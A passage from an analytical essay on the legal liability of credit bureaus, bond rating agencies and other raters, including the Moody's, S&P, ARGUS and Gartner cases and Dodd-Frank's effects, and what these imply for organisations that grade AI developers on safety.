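The bureaus reply that credit-repair firms swamp them with template disputes to try to remove accurate debts from customers' reports. The rules do reward this practice. If 4% of disputed entries change or disappear because the furnisher fails to answer, a firm that disputes 100 true debts can expect to clear about four without evidence. In 2002, when 16% of disputes ended in deletion for lack of an answer, it could have expected to clear 16.

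The CFPB acknowledged in 2012 that some credit-repair firms encouraged people to dispute valid debts. Its new leadership describes the complaint system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the agency partly blames AI tools and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

Complaints doubled two years running, but there is no sign that credit reports became twice as inaccurate each year, so errors alone cannot plausibly explain the rise. Easier ways of writing complaints are a more likely cause. The number of complaints still does not show that most are false. Each bureau has files on more than 200 million adults, and if 21% of them could get a material entry changed, as in the FTC's study, that would be over 40 million people. A 2011 study that the trade association itself commissioned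 also suggests that ordinary consumers' disputes are usually justified. In that study, 86% of disputes led to a change or deletion, though some of those changes may also have been automatic updates.

Groundless complaints also cannot account for the fall in Experian's relief rate. Suppose complaints about Experian doubled in 2025, in line with the total, and every additional one was groundless. If the company had treated the rest as before, its rate would have fallen from 20% to about 10%. It fell below 1%, which would have required a twentyfold increase in complaints. The companies report their own outcomes, so Experian may have changed how it classifies its responses. Otherwise, it must have become much less willing to grant relief. Groundless complaints could explain a halving of TransUnion's rate, but only if the quality of complaints suddenly fell in the summer of 2025, because the rate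 had stayed steady while total complaints doubled in 2024.

Repeated disputes are just as hard to interpret. In 2012 one bureau told the CFPB that about 16% of its disputes were identical to earlier ones that the furnisher had recently checked. Some of these may have come from credit-repair firms, and others from people whose valid complaints had failed the first time. If someone disputed an item more than twice within 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed that any further disputes about it were frivolous. According to the CFPB, Equifax had no effective way to tell whether its own failure had caused the repeated disputes.

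Using a template is also not a reliable sign of bad faith. The letters in the FTC's study followed a form similar to one on the agency's website, and 79% of disputants obtained a change. A bureau that rejected all such letters would have denied them those changes.

The CFPB revised its complaint portal in 2026, partly to remind people to use the credit bureaus' own dispute procedure first. Consumer groups objected that the new hurdles would scare people away (National Association of Consumer Advocates, *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number*). Extra steps may deter an individual with a real error more than a firm that has automated its paperwork.

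AI raters deal with a handful of companies, so they are unlikely to face millions of disputes. But a company could use a language model to draft hundreds of objections in an afternoon, most of them quibbles, and a small nonprofit might concede some of them to meet its publication date. Requiring evidence with each objection would discourage quibbles, and the rater can group objections that rely on the same document and answer them together. If a company raises a point again, the rater should first check whether anyone read the evidence last time.

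## 1999 to 2007: ratings defended as protected opinion

Consumers can dispute their credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a company or school district has no such right against an agency that rates its bonds. A bond issuer that thought its rating was wrong had to sue, and the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion, which nobody can prove false. Federal appeals courts accepted this defence for bond ratings in 1999 and 2007, and for a safety rating of an airline charter firm in 2005. In 2010 a California court applied it to a ranking of software vendors.

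### What a bond rating is and who pays for it

A bond rating is a forecast, expressed as a grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had ten investment grades and eleven lower ones, known as junk. Borrowers with junk ratings usually pay more interest.

Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions. By the mid-2000s, about 90% of the agencies' revenue came from issuers, the companies and public bodies that sell bonds. The figure comes from a paper by the law professor Frank Partnoy, which Varma quotes in *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*. Agencies also publish unsolicited ratings of issuers that have not hired them, which is how most AI raters work.

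### A negative outlook two hours into a sale

In October 1993 the Jefferton County school district in Colorado refinanced part of its debt. It had hired Moody's in the past but this time chose two other agencies, so Moody's received no payment or information from the district. The new bonds sold well at first. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's told its subscribers and news services that the outlook on the district's debt was "negative". It cited "ongoing financial pressures", due in part to past underfunding by the state and a new limit on tax increases. Dow Jones repeated the outlook within minutes. According to the district, orders then stopped, several buyers cancelled, and it lost $769,000 because it had to offer a higher interest rate.

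The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors. Education Week (1996) reported Moody's response that it already rated the district's older bonds and owed their holders an analysis. No court decided who was right, because Moody's won before either side had to prove its account.

In *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999), the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The district accepted that the two causes named in the article were real, but argued that the article falsely implied that the district was not creditworthy and that Moody's had based its view on current information. The district's last financial report to Moody's was more than a year old.

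Judge Henry answered that two analysts could disagree about the district's credit without either having a fact wrong, because one might stress the legal limits on taxes and the other the rising value of local property. "Ongoing financial pressures" might refer to anything from court decisions to labour costs, so readers could not draw a specific claim from it. The district also could not identify anything in the article that was out of date.

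Vague wording therefore helped Moody's win, but the Tenth Circuit warned that the word "opinion" would not have been enough by itself. Moody's had boasted in its brief of the "proven objectivity" of its opinions, and the court saw no reason to protect an opinion sold on that basis if parts of it were materially false.

The district had also sued Moody's for interfering with its contracts and wanted to add antitrust claims, but the judges held that a bad motive does not make a protected opinion unlawful. These laws therefore did not stop Moody's from using harsh opinions to punish issuers that did not hire it, as the district alleged it had done.

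### A downgrade that the company had paid for

Compuware, a software company, hired Moody's in late 1999 for $225,000 and received the second-lowest investment grade. Compuware later sued IBM, one of its most important partners and customers. When Moody's asked for more information about the dispute, Compuware replied with one short paragraph. In July 2002 a Moody's committee voted to lower the rating two levels, to the highest junk grade, although Compuware had $270 million in cash and had borrowed nothing under the credit agreement that Moody's was rating.

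Moody's sent Compuware the draft before publishing it. Compuware's chief financial officer asked Moody's to remove one wrong word from IBM's name and objected that the downgrade was unjustified. Moody's removed the word but kept the downgrade.

In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Moody's. It held that the rating was a prediction that depended on a subjective weighing of complex factors, and so could not be defamatory. The claim over the rest of the report failed because Compuware, which both sides agreed was a public figure, had no good evidence of actual malice. Compuware complained that the report left out $65 million of its investments, but it had not asked Moody's to include them when it saw the draft.

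The Sixth Circuit said that offering a review "greatly diminishes any indicia of actual malice". The trial judge had gone further and treated Compuware as having consented to everything in the draft that it did not challenge. The appeals judges rejected this because the company had plainly objected to the downgrade. Pre-publication review can therefore help a rater show good faith, but the company keeps its right to sue.

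Compuware had also sued for breach of contract. Michigan law implies a promise of skill and care in service contracts, and Compuware wanted its fees back because Moody's had allegedly broken that promise. The majority held that Compuware had to prove actual malice for this claim too, which no appeals court had previously required for a contract claim. The judges reasoned that Moody's had promised only to publish its opinion and that the harm was to Compuware's reputation, so the claim was really a defamation claim based on negligence.

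Judge Rogers disagreed because Moody's had chosen to sell a service, whereas a newspaper has no agreement with its critics. He imagined a radio announcer who is paid to praise a car dealer but carelessly says the cars "don't last long" instead of "don't waste gas". Under the majority's rule, he argued, a dealer who was a public figure could not get his money back. The majority replied that its ruling did not cover express promises. But Rogers had the better argument, because a customer who pays for an analysis would normally expect a careful one without having to write that into the contract.

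Most AI raters have no contract with the companies they grade, but they may make express promises during a review, such as to keep a company's documents confidential. Both opinions in *Compuware* discussed a 1991 Supreme Court decision that allowed a man to sue newspapers that had named him after promising not to. A rater that published a document it had promised to keep confidential could face a similar claim, even if its grade were a protected opinion.

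### Orange County and a rating that was too high

Orange County, California, went bankrupt in 1994 after its treasurer, Robert Citron, bet public money on low interest rates. The county's investment pools lost more than $1.6 billion. The county then sued the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had given its short-term debt top ratings in 1993 and 1994. The county argued that these ratings were too favourable and that lower ones would have stopped Citron from borrowing more.

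In *County of Orange v. McGraw Hill Companies, Inc* (1999), a suit against S&P's owner, Judge Taylor of the federal court for the Central District of California required proof of actual malice for both the contract and the negligence claims. He dismissed the claims about 1993, when S&P's analysts had been uneasy about Citron's strategy but interest rates had not yet risen. He let the claims about 1994 continue. Handwritten notes of a conference call in May 1994 showed that analysts knew of about $1 billion in paper losses and that a further rise in rates could mean "disaster". S&P had nevertheless kept its top ratings and reassured the press.

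Taylor also rejected S&P's argument that nobody could prove a rating false. The *Compuware* judges cited his order to support their contract ruling but described the facts backwards, writing that S&P had called the county's finances "fundamentally unsound". Their mistake obscures the threat to S&P, which was that a jury might have found that it published grades its own analysts had strong reason to think false.

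S&P settled the case in June 1999, before a jury heard it. It refunded $140,000 in fees and admitted nothing, although the county had claimed more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *County Closes Books on Bankruptcy Story* (1999). John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, called this a "very token settlement". The county had lost several rulings, and continuing the suit would probably have delayed the distribution of $860.7 million recovered from its other lawsuits.

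Notes like these could also be evidence against an AI rater. If a researcher writes that a finding looks wrong and the rater publishes it unchanged, a company can use the note to argue actual malice. It is better to record how the doubt was checked and why the finding stayed than to discourage staff from writing down their doubts, which would hide errors.

### A safety rating of an airline charter firm

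Aviation Research Group/US (ARGUS) rates the safety of firms that hire out aircraft. Businesses that charter planes paid as much as $20,000 a month for full access to its ratings, or $249 for one report, according to a Forbes article quoted in Overlawyered's *Legal hazards of rating air safety* (2005).

ARGUS searches public databases for each firm's accidents, incidents and enforcement actions. Its analysts score each event from 1 to 10 for severity and can override the computer-generated score. Recent events count for more, and those older than ten years are excluded. ARGUS then compares each firm's total with those of similarly sized firms. A firm within one standard deviation of its group's median gets a Silver rating, and the lowest grade is "Does Not Qualify".

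In 2001 ARGUS gave Aviation Charter, a Minnesota firm, its lowest grade. The following year one of the firm's planes crashed, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven other people, and the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported the rating. The firm asked ARGUS how it had arrived at the grade, concluded that the method was flawed, and sued when ARGUS refused to retract the grade.

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the ratings firm ARGUS in *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005). The judges thought that a rating with no stated basis would probably have been unprovable. Because ARGUS had based its rating on public data, they had to consider how it had used them. ARGUS had chosen which records to prioritise, judged their severity and "defined 'safety' relative to its own methodology". The rating was therefore a subjective conclusion, even though a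 court could check the records behind it.

The judges did check the factual statements. The president of ARGUS had told the newspaper that the firm had "a history of problems". This was true, since the report listed an earlier fatal crash, an unauthorised flight by a drunken student pilot and several in-flight equipment failures. The newspaper also reported that the firm and its affiliates had faced 15 enforcement actions, but most were administrative measures such as warning notices, which the Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes from legal enforcement.

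The Eighth Circuit assumed that the mistake came from ARGUS, but found that it could not have harmed the firm's reputation. The newspaper explained in the next sentence that most of the matters were minor or administrative and that none had led to a fine. It also reported much worse news in the same article, including the pilot's apparent conviction for fraud. The newspaper's explanation therefore helped ARGUS win. Without it, the firm would have had a false statement about specific events to sue over, though it would still have had to prove fault, and the trial judge had found no evidence of actual malice.

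An AI rater would make the same kind of mistake if it wrote that a regulator had taken enforcement action against a developer when the regulator had only sent a letter asking questions. The rater's researchers should use the regulator's own term for what it did.

Aviation Charter's federal false advertising claim failed because ARGUS was not a competitor. An AI developer that published safety scores for its rivals would not have that defence.

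ARGUS faced another challenge after a plane operated by East Coast Jets crashed in Minnesota in July 2008, killing all eight people on board. ARGUS changed the firm's rating from Platinum, its highest, to "not rated", as it routinely did after an accident. AIN's *ARG/US Prevails in Charter Safety Rating Challenge* (2008) reported that the dispute ended in ARGUS's favour less than six weeks after the crash. A rater can similarly suspend a grade while it investigates a serious incident, without implying that it knows who was at fault.

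### A ranking of software vendors

Gartner, a research company, advises businesses on which technology to buy. Its *Magic Quadrant* reports use 15 weighted criteria to plot vendors on a chart by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Starting in 2005, Gartner placed ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, among the "Niche Players" every year. ZL's larger competitor Symantec was a "Leader". ZL claimed that its own product searched faster, more accurately and more completely, and sued Gartner for $132 million, according to Daily Research News' *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009).

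Judge Fogel of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in 2009 but let ZL revise it. He permanently dismissed the revised version in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2010). An AI company could make most of ZL's arguments against a safety rating.

| ZL's argument | Judge Fogel's answer |
|---|---|
| Gartner advertised a "rigorous mathematical model" and "ultimate objectivity". | A formula that combines subjective assessments still produces an opinion. "Objectivity" only meant that Gartner was unprejudiced. |
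| Gartner invites vendors to correct factual errors, so its reports must be factual. | A report can contain both facts and opinions. Gartner could correct its list of the email systems that ZL supports, but the ranking was not a factual error. |
| Gartner keeps most of its data secret. | A rater does not have to disclose all the facts behind an opinion that implies no specific false one. |
| Vendors pay Gartner for its analysts' time, so it is biased. | A financial interest does not remove the protection of pure opinion. |

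The second answer means that a rater can ask companies to point out factual errors before publication without legally turning its grade into a statement of fact.

Fogel contrasted the ranking with a television commentator's remark that Rain-X, a windscreen treatment, "didn't work". The remark implied that the product failed to do what its maker sold it to do, and a test could check that. The commentator still won the case because the maker did not rebut his evidence.

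The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Fogel's decision in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts. The court noted that only one of the 15 criteria directly concerned the product and that nothing suggested Gartner had tested it. Gartner had relied on customers, surveys and references supplied by vendors.

This makes the ruling a weaker precedent for Artificial Analysis, which does test AI models. The share of harmful requests that a model refused in a particular test is a measurement a developer can check, but giving refusals more weight than helpful answers is a judgement.

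The opinion defence can also damage a rater's credibility. ZL argued that Gartner was misleading customers who expected more than "mere opinions", according to Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit ‘misleading’*. Gartner had advertised its research as objective and based on facts, then told a judge that its ranking asserted no fact. Both claims can be true, but a rater will look less evasive if its reports have always separated evidence from judgement.

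### Which features mattered most

Every rater whose grades the courts treated as opinion had weighed many factors that reasonable people could have weighed differently. That mattered more than whether the rater published its method or evidence, since Moody's had disclosed only two reasons for its outlook on Jefferson County and Gartner kept most of its data private. But disclosure still helps, and the Tenth Circuit listed earlier cases in which judges protected harsh conclusions because readers could see the facts behind them.

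Cautious wording also helped raters defend themselves. Gartner presented its rankings as its own views and subject to change, while ARGUS warned customers that its data might contain errors and urged them to check official sources. But no disclaimer will excuse a rater that knows a statement is false. Wide publication helped too, and Judge Taylor contrasted Orange County's ratings, which either side could publicise, with the confidential report about Greenmoss Builders.

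The Future of Life Institute's letter grades fit these cases well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more exposed because many of its 100 indicators record whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, so a wrongly withheld point may rest on a false statement. The index's total score is safer. Fogel cited a ruling that protected the website Avvo's numerical ratings of lawyers because two people could use the same data and reach very different scores.

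Raters can also be sued over what they claim about themselves. When the US government sued S&P in 2013, it accused the agency of breaking its public promise that its ratings would be objective and unaffected by its business interests. Lichtman (2013), a law professor, thought this claim was stronger than a challenge to the ratings themselves would have been, because it concerned factual assurances. An AI rater that calls itself independent while taking money from a company it grades would be open to similar criticism.

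### Journalism or a paid service?

Defenders of credit rating agencies compare them with the financial press. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told a congressional committee that the First Amendment protects speakers regardless of whether they are newspapers or make a profit. Volokh (2009) thought that even a flat fee from the rated company probably made no difference, since car magazines review their advertisers' cars. He made exceptions for payment for a favourable review, advice tailored to one client, and some confidential ratings sent to only a few people. Bailey (2016) calls rating agencies and the newspaper "indistinguishable" under the First Amendment in the full title of *The New York Times and Credit Rating Agencies*.

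In 1990 Gregory Husisian argued that liability for negligence would discourage agencies from publishing useful ratings, and that competition should keep them careful instead. The Tenth Circuit quoted him in *Jefferson County*.

A journalist at TIME rejected the comparison with the press. He conceded that advertisers paid the magazine, but said he did not know in advance who they would be. He added that companies did not have to pay him to write about them and that no law relied on his opinions.

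The last difference is central to Partnoy's work. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), he asked whether a top bond rating differs from a restaurant's Michelin stars or a film critic's thumbs up. He called ratings "regulatory licenses" because, when the law lets certain investors buy only highly rated bonds, an issuer needs the grade to reach them, whether or not anybody finds it informative. Carr (2018), in *No “Market” for Truth*, likewise notes that ratings determine which securities count as investment grade under federal and state law.

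This weakens Husisian's argument, because an agency whose ratings the law requires can keep its customers even after it has been wrong. Nagy's *Credit Rating Agencies and the First Amendment* concluded that the Constitution should not protect the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities. Heggen's *Not Always the World's Shortest Editorial* took a middle position, arguing that some of the agencies' work is professional speech, like the advice of a lawyer, who can be sued for negligence.

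The Justice Department drew a similar line in 2009. Its legal opinion, *Mandatory Registration of Credit Rating Agencies*, considered a proposal to make the agencies register with the government. The proposal exempted agencies that took no money from issuers and published their ratings only in genuine newspapers, magazines or financial publications. The department thought a law with this exemption would be constitutional.

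The objection is strongest when an issuer pays for a grade that the law requires and the grade is too generous. Investors who lost money on such ratings later made similar arguments in court. The objection is much weaker against unsolicited low grades with no legal effect, such as those in the *AI Safety Index*. SaferAI's help with G42's framework comes closer to what the objection criticises, although SaferAI disclosed it. If governments began to require a minimum safety grade from companies that sell them AI, the raters would be much more like bond-rating agencies, and companies would have a stronger case for a legal right to a careful assessment and an appeal.

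## 2009 to 2017: liability to investors, and what it did to accuracy

The plaintiffs in the cases that established the opinion defence between 1999 and 2007 were usually rated parties that objected to a low grade. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors who had trusted a high grade began to sue. They sued for fraud or negligent misrepresentation rather than defamation, because the ratings had not damaged their reputations. Fraud requires proof that the agency knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that causes someone who relies on it to lose money. Courts now had to decide whom a rating was meant to guide and whether the agency had reasonable grounds for it.

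Some of the largest claims concerned structured investment vehicles, or SIVs, which banks and fund managers set up. An SIV sold short-term notes to buy longer-term assets that paid more, including securities backed by home loans, and repaid the notes as they fell due by selling new ones. If nobody wanted the new notes, the managers planned to sell the assets, and the agencies gave the notes their highest ratings on that basis. But when panic set in, buyers avoided both the notes and the assets. Only 28 SIVs ever existed, according to the California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014). They held nearly half a trillion dollars by 2007, and none survived.

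### Ratings for a select group

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other large investors bought notes from a structured investment vehicle called Cheyne, then sued Moody's, S&P and the bank that had arranged the deal, Morgan Stanley. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank et al v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, Judge Scheindlin (2009) of the federal court in New York dismissed most of the claims but let the fraud claims continue. As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* explains, she accepted that the First Amendment normally protects rating agencies unless they acted with actual malice. She did not apply that rule to the Cheyne ratings because the agencies had given them only to a select group of investors.

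Scheindlin also held that investors could challenge an opinion if the agency did not "genuinely and reasonably believe it" or had no factual basis for it, according to PLANADVISER's *Judge Rejects Free Speech Shield for Credit Raters*. She noted that the agencies' fees were more than three times the normal rate and depended on their giving the desired ratings.

Her exception for select groups matters most to investors who can prove only carelessness. It matters less in a fraud case, because a plaintiff who proves fraud has already shown knowledge or recklessness, which is most of what actual malice requires.

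The agencies disputed that there was any "select group". In a related case about another SIV, they argued in their *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012) that the phrase covered a changing collection of thousands of institutional investors. Scheindlin refused to reconsider. A federal judge in California had already answered the same point, saying that such investors were an identifiable group however many there were, and that the agencies knew they would rely on the ratings.

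In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, Scheindlin (2012) allowed part of the fraud case to go to trial. The defendants settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial was due to start (according to the investors' law firm, Robbins Geller), so no jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent.

### When a rating is more than a prediction

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had invested about $1.3 billion in notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs. It sued the rating agencies, alleging only carelessness, and said it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $1 billion. The agencies asked for early dismissal under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts dismiss suits over speech on public issues unless the plaintiff shows that the claim has at least minimal merit. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the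 law covered the ratings but found that CalPERS had shown enough merit for the suit to continue.

The agencies argued that a rating is a prediction of whether a borrower will repay, not a statement of fact. The court thought these ratings also described the SIVs' current condition. The agencies knew what the SIVs owned, which was a closely guarded secret in the market. They charged for continuous monitoring and withdrew ratings that no longer fitted, so a AAA rating still in force indicated to investors that the SIV was currently sound. The agencies had also set requirements for the SIVs' capital and assets, so they were partly rating their own design. According to CalPERS, they earned $300,000 to $1 million for rating a typical SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of similar size.

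Under California law, people who give professional opinions owe a duty of care to those they intend to influence in a particular kind of transaction, but not to everyone who might read the opinion. Federal law allowed only certain large investors to buy SIV notes, and the agencies expected their ratings to appear in the sales documents. The agencies had told readers not to rely on ratings when making investment decisions. The judges thought this disclaimer did not defeat the claim, because it did not address the allegation that the agencies had no reasonable basis for the ratings. CalPERS's own rules required minimum ratings for such investments, which was evidence that its managers had relied on them.

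The agencies had also posted the ratings on public websites and sent them to Bloomberg and Reuters. The court held that this did not automatically entitle them to the protection of the actual malice rule, but left open whether the rule applied. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016, so the courts never decided the question.

Ohio pension funds were less successful. They sued over top ratings on 308 mortgage-backed securities, on which they said they had lost $457 million. In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal. As it had in *Compuware*, the court described ratings as predictive opinions. It also found that the funds did not belong to a limited group to which the agencies owed a duty of care.

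The facts explain part of the difference. CalPERS had bought an obscure product in a market closed to ordinary investors, and former employees of the agencies had described how they helped to shape it. The Ohio funds had bought hundreds of securities in a much larger market. But the two courts also disagreed about what a rating means, and the California ruling only allowed the case to continue.

### The figure that S&P did not check

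An Australian court did decide whether S&P had been careless. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro created a product that let investors bet up to 15 times their money on two indices of corporate credit risk. It was designed to increase the bets after losses, to win back what had been lost. The investors would either reach their target within ten years or lose about 90% of their money. To earn S&P's AAA rating, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated outcomes.

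The result depended heavily on volatility, a measure of how sharply the indices moved. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that average volatility had been 15%, but it had been about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the figure itself but did not. It also assumed that the indices would stay near their then low level for one year before rising. Had it assumed two years, the product would have missed the AAA threshold even with the 15% volatility figure.

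By October 2006 S&P had realised that 15% was too low and decided to use 25%. But it treated a new Australian version of the product as a copy of an earlier one and gave it a AAA rating on 31 October without running the model again. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings called them "analytical bs at its worst" in an internal discussion. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the notes and lost more than 90% of their money.

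In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd*, Justice Jagot (2012) held that by rating the notes AAA, S&P told investors that it thought the notes extremely likely to pay and that it had reached this opinion carefully and on reasonable grounds. She found that neither was true and that S&P knew it. S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the notes each had to pay a third of the councils' losses.

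In 2014, three appeal judges upheld the findings of negligence and misleading conduct against S&P. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes the case as the first believed to have produced such a judgment against a rating agency. Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains that S&P owed the councils a duty of care even though it had no contract with them and had issued disclaimers. But the law firm CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that sophisticated investors, and buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to establish a duty.

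Jagot asked whether a reasonably competent agency could have given the rating with the information available, not whether S&P should have foreseen the financial crisis. An AI rater that copies an important safety figure from a developer without checking it would repeat S&P's first mistake. S&P's second mistake was to correct the volatility figure only for future products. A rater that finds a mistake in its scoring should recalculate the grades it has already published, including the favourable ones that no company will dispute.

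### Promises of objectivity

In 2013 the US government sued S&P over its public claims of independence. S&P argued that its promises of objectivity were too vague to be false, but the trial judge refused to dismiss the case. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts about how business concerns had affected its work. Moody's settled a similar dispute for $864 million in January 2017.

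Judge Fogel read Gartner's advertising as promising only that Gartner would be unprejudiced, and a rater that lets fees influence its grades breaks even that promise.

### New laws, and an unexpected response

Congress had already changed the law in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act declared that the work of credit rating agencies was fundamentally commercial and should face the same standards of liability as the work of auditors and securities analysts. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) describes the Act's two main changes to liability.

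Section 933 made it easier to begin a suit for securities fraud. An investor can now allege a guilty state of mind by giving facts that show the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably, or to obtain reasonable verification from an independent source. Carelessness alone is still not enough, but the allegation can rest on what the agency failed to check as well as on what it believed.

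A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement. If it quotes an auditor or other expert in that statement with the expert's consent, investors can sue the expert over a material error without proving fraud. An SEC rule exempted rating agencies from this liability until Congress repealed the rule in Section 939G. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings in registration statements.

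Federal rules required many sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose ratings in the same documents, and their market froze. On 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the Act, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against it for leaving the ratings out. They extended this relief indefinitely in November. Companies selling ordinary bonds omitted the ratings, and the agencies continued to publish them elsewhere. Congress had tried to make the agencies liable to investors for the ratings in these documents, but the main effect was that sellers left the ratings out.

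The European Union set a higher threshold for liability in 2013. Under Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies, investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency breaks a listed rule intentionally or with gross negligence and this affects a rating. An investor must have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. An issuer cannot claim if the breach resulted from misleading information it supplied. The European law therefore covers ratings that are too low as well as too high, whereas the American changes mainly helped investors who had trusted a high rating.

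### Did liability make ratings more accurate?

Dodd-Frank could have encouraged agencies to investigate more carefully, but also to lower their ratings. If a highly rated company defaults, investors and regulators may blame the agency, but they are unlikely to complain about a low rating for a company that survives.

To find out which happened, Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 announcements by Moody's, S&P and Fitch about ratings of American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. These included new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and confirmations. They left out financial companies. The agencies made 18,606 of the announcements before the Act and 8,019 after it.

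| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ (highest junk grade) | BBB− (lowest investment grade) |
| Junk ratings on bonds that did not default within a year, as a share of all announcements | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price around a downgrade, relative to the market | 2.46% | 1.25% |

After adjusting for profits, debt, company size, the riskiness of the shares and similar factors, the researchers found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. A bond that previously had an even chance of being rated junk would now have about a 54% chance. The first two rows suggest that ratings became more generous because they don't adjust for the economic recovery and the improvement in companies' finances.

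Dimitrov and colleagues also counted false warnings, defined as junk ratings on bonds that did not default within a year. After a similar adjustment, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high as before, an increase of about 14 percentage points for an average bond. The market reacted less to downgrades, as the table shows, but its reaction to upgrades did not change significantly. They concluded that the agencies had lowered grades to protect their reputations and that investors had learned to discount the downgrades.

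Their best evidence for this motive comes from differences between industries. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P protect their reputations more carefully where they face less competition from Fitch, because they have more future income to lose. In the quarter of the sample where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a junk rating rose 2.27 times after the Act and the odds of a false warning rose 8.2 times. The average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.49% to 0.40%. In the other industries, the Act did not significantly affect rating levels or how bond prices responded to downgrades.

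The timing also fits. The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier starting dates, when Congress was still debating the bill, and found weaker effects. The changes in ratings grew as the bill became more certain to pass.

### What else could explain the results

The finding about false warnings is weaker than it looks, because most junk bonds do not default within a year and a BB rating does not predict that they will. Even an accurate BB rating would nearly always count as a false warning, so the measure is close to a count of junk ratings. The researchers acknowledged that their definition was strict and got similar results when they allowed two years, or counted only ratings of B+ or lower. But many of those bonds would not be expected to default either.

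The study also had little chance of detecting the improvement Congress wanted. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so the agencies had no errors of that kind to reduce. The study excluded structured products such as SIV notes, where the worst mistakes had occurred, because the crisis had changed that market too much for a fair comparison.

The market's weaker response to downgrades is better evidence, since investors had money at stake, although the change in share prices was significant only at the 10% level. It has other possible causes:

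- After the Act, agencies changed ratings by fewer steps at a time, and a smaller downgrade should move prices less.
- Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that let companies share confidential information with the agencies. With less private information, a downgrade would tell investors less. But as *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) notes, the agencies expected little effect on their access.
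- The Act told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so a downgrade would force fewer investors to sell. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies became less likely to seek a third rating near the boundary between junk and investment grade, and that such ratings had much less influence on borrowing costs.
- Investors may have lost confidence in the agencies because of the crisis itself. The accounting researcher Ed deHaan found in 2017 that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though markets relied on them less.

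DeHaan's result is the most direct challenge, because it suggests investors may have discounted ratings even as the ratings improved. But a general loss of confidence does not readily explain why the response to downgrades weakened mainly where Fitch had little business.

Dimitrov and colleagues also checked whether any recession would produce the same pattern. After the 2001 recession, ratings also fell and false warnings became more common, so both can happen without Dodd-Frank. But those changes were unrelated to Fitch's market share, and the market's response to downgrades did not weaken. The study provides fairly good evidence that one-sided liability made the agencies more cautious, and weaker evidence that it made ratings less accurate.

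Caution can harm rated companies in any case. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings issued less debt and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, and attributed this to fear of a further downgrade.

### Who could sue an AI rater over a good grade

An insurer or a customer may sue an AI rater over a good grade, just as a developer may sue over a bad one. Suppose Calder Mutual, an invented insurer, covers businesses against harm from the model made by Tarnwick AI, the invented developer from the earlier example. A rater has given Tarnwick a B+ for testing, so Calder charges a low premium. The model then leaks customers' records, and Calder pays out $20 million. The rater had accepted Tarnwick's statement that an outside firm had tested the model for such leaks, but no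 test had taken place.

If the B+ came from a free public index, Calder would probably lose in an American court. The rater did not publish the index to guide insurers in particular, and there is a strong argument that the actual malice rule protects a public report on AI safety. If it does, Calder would have to prove more than carelessness.

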